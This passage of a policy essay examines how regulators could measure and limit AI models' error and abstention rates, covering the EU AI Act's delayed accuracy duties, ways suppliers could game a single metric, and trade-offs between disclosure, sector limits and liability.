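The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee an AI system be able to ignore, override or reverse its output and to stop it safely. The system's design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. However, the AI Act doesn't explicitly require the system to tell them when an answer is doubtful.

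None of the three articles mentions abstention. A supplier could reasonably treat frequent abstention as a limitation that users need to know about, and a regulator might insist that it do so, but the wording allows suppliers to report accuracy alone. It also doesn't specify whether accuracy means the share of all questions answered correctly or the share of given answers that are correct. In the September results, Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of all questions correctly, and 87% of the answers it gave were correct. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 63% and 77%. Suppliers could truthfully declare either figure. Argon would look better if each supplier declared its higher figure, while Astra would look better if both declared accuracy over all questions.

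Technical standards may settle this. The European standards bodies are writing one on accuracy and robustness, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing from the German standards institute DIN, dates the draft January 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews finished standards and can then give them official standing, which means authorities presume that a system following them complies with the AI Act.

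The accuracy duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
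| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without declaring its accuracy under the act. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside such a system would count as a significant change. A buyer would have good reason to think it would, since one model can abstain on more than twice as many questions as another.

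The new regulation also allows the EU to limit the duties in these three articles for products whose safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products and duties this covers. For medical AI, the rules on reporting abstentions could therefore come mainly from device law.

### How suppliers can game a single number

If regulators were to set a required level for only one number, a supplier could game it by changing how often its model abstains, just as it could game a one-sided target in a contract.

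In this invented example, a model is given 100 cases. It would get 49 of the 50 easy ones right, 24 of the 30 moderate ones and 8 of the 20 hard ones. The supplier decides which cases the model answers.

| Cases answered | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers wrong | Loss at k = 3 | Loss at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 49 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 53 | 60 |
| Easy and moderate | 73 | 7 | 20 | 9% | 41 | 90 |
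| Easy, moderate and half the hard ones | 77 | 13 | 10 | 14% | 49 | 140 |
| All | 81 | 19 | 0 | 19% | 57 | 190 |

If a rule allows at most 5% of answers to be wrong, the supplier can comply by having the model answer only the easy cases. Half of the users then get no answer, including many whom the model would have answered correctly. If a rule requires the model to answer at least 90% of cases, the model has to answer some of the hard ones, and it gets most of those wrong. A user with a k of 3 would want the model to answer the easy and moderate cases but not the hard ones, and both rules prohibit that.

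The obvious remedy is to set limits on both the error rate among answers and the share of cases answered. If at most 10% of answers may be wrong and the model must answer at least 75% of cases, only the second row passes. The supplier then can't pass by improving one figure at the expense of the other. To pass both limits by a wider margin, it needs a model that is more accurate or better at abstaining when it would be wrong.

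This works only if the supplier can't choose the cases. If the supplier added 200 easy cases, a model that answers everything would be wrong on 23 of 300, or about 8%, and would pass both limits without having improved. An independent body should therefore choose the cases and keep them private, as Artificial Analysis does with its questions. The body should also test the version and settings that customers will use, which is close to what the FDA recommends for diagnostic tests.

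Even when the test cases are fixed, a supplier could exploit how testers mark hedged replies. Suppose a model writes "probably 40 mg, but check the label". If testers count this as an answer when 40 mg is right and as an abstention when it is wrong, hedging raises coverage without adding errors. Testers need to classify the reply before they know whether it is right.

The minimum coverage should also apply only to cases that have an answer. Otherwise, correctly declining a question that lacks a necessary detail brings a model closer to failing the minimum, which gives the supplier a reason to let it guess.

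A harder problem is that both figures are averages. If the 20 hard cases in the example were all from patients with cataracts, the model would pass with 80% coverage while abstaining on all of them. Reporting both figures for each patient group would reveal this.

### Disclose the figures and let users choose

Even with reliable figures for accuracy and abstention, a regulator has to decide how to use them. The lightest approach would be to make suppliers publish the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a common set of cases, at several confidence thresholds where the model allows it. Users would then choose the model and the threshold. Neither the EU AI Act nor the US purchasing rules for federal agencies clearly require this.

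The best argument for this approach is that k varies so much between users. It was 1.25 for the online shop in the earlier example and 9 or 19 for the clinic, so any limit that suited one would be wrong for the other. Two clinics may also differ, if one has a specialist in the building and the other refers patients to a hospital two hours away. The clinics know their own circumstances, but a regulator usually doesn't. Published counts also remain useful as models improve, whereas a fixed limit goes out of date.

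The weakness of disclosure is that users will choose a model according to their own costs. The free legal advice service, for example, had a k of about 0.7 instead of 14 because it left out its clients' losses. With better disclosure, it would know more precisely how many tenants the model would mislead, but it would still choose the model that costs it less.

A deployer can also ignore the people who are refused an answer. Suppose an insurer runs a health advice line at night. Each wrong answer does $200 of harm, and the insurer pays for all of it. An abstention costs the insurer $2, but the caller loses $50 on average through worry, a wasted trip or late treatment. The insurer's own k is 100, so it would release an answer only at 99% confidence. If it counted the callers' losses, k would be 200 ÷ 52, or about 3.8, and it would need only 74% confidence. Callers are unlikely to complain,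 because they never find out that the system withheld a good answer.

### Set limits for each sector

A regulator could instead set a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage for each sector. This protects people who have no say in which system is used on them. A patient can't inspect a clinic's model or adjust its threshold, and a tenant may not know that a model was used. Such limits are workable, since IDx-DR had targets for sensitivity and specificity before its trial began. A minimum coverage also protects the callers in the last example, whom a limit on errors can't protect.

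Separate limits on errors and coverage can exclude the better system. A rule might, for example, allow errors on at most 5% of all cases and require at least 80% coverage.

| | Wrong | Abstained | Verdict | Loss per 100 cases at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 20% | passes | 45 |
| System B | 6% | 1% | fails | 31 |

System B makes one more error per 100 cases than System A but answers 19 more, so it is better whenever an error is less than 19 times as bad as an abstention. A regulator could choose k, the number of abstentions it considers as bad as one error, and limit the total loss (k × error rate + abstention rate) instead of limiting errors and abstentions separately. At k = 5, a limit of 40 units per 100 cases would admit System B and exclude System A. The regulator would also have to state k openly, a judgment that separate limits leave unstated.

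Regulators would find it hard to set limits such as minimum coverage for a whole sector. ChestLink leaves most scans to a radiologist, which does little harm, but it would fail almost any minimum designed for a medical chatbot. Regulators would have to set the limits for each use, according to who takes over when the system abstains.

A limit can also do harm if the regulator ignores what people would have without the system. A sensitivity requirement of 90% would have kept IDx-DR off the market. But Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by examining the eye directly. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR was no test.

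Regulators would also need to revise limits for language models often. Models have improved so fast that a limit demanding in November 2025 would have excluded very few of them by September 2026.

### Rely on liability

The third approach is to make deployers or suppliers pay for the harm their systems cause and let them decide how to avoid it. In principle, this makes them account for losses that fall on other people. If the legal advice service had to compensate every tenant it misled, it would choose a more cautious model without any regulator having to estimate k. Liability also adjusts to each use, since a shop that gives a wrong answer about a pan would owe far less than a clinic that gives a wrong dose.

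Most people harmed by an error never claim compensation. At Zellinger and Thomson's rate of one claim per 1,500 diagnostic errors, a clinic would bear the full cost of errors that each do $10,000 of harm only if payouts averaged $15 million, not $500,000. Some victims don't know that an AI system was involved, and others can't prove that its answer caused their loss. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it does little for someone who has lost their sight.

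Liability is weaker still for people who are refused an answer. Someone given a wrong dose can point to it, but someone given no dose would have to show what the system would have said and that it would have helped. If courts compensate harm from wrong answers but not from refusals, even a perfect system of claims would push deployers toward the insurer's 99% threshold.

The right mix of disclosure, limits and liability depends on who bears the losses. A shop takes most of the losses from its model's wrong answers and abstentions, so disclosure is probably enough for it. Limits are easier to justify for clinics, benefits offices and other services where the losses fall on people who didn't choose the system and seldom sue. Deployers who ignore the limits or misreport their results can then be held liable.

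All of this requires the same counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The EU could obtain them without changing the AI Act, because the standard on accuracy is still a draft. The standard could require every declared accuracy figure to come with the error rate and the abstention rate on the same cases, for each group of users large enough to measure.
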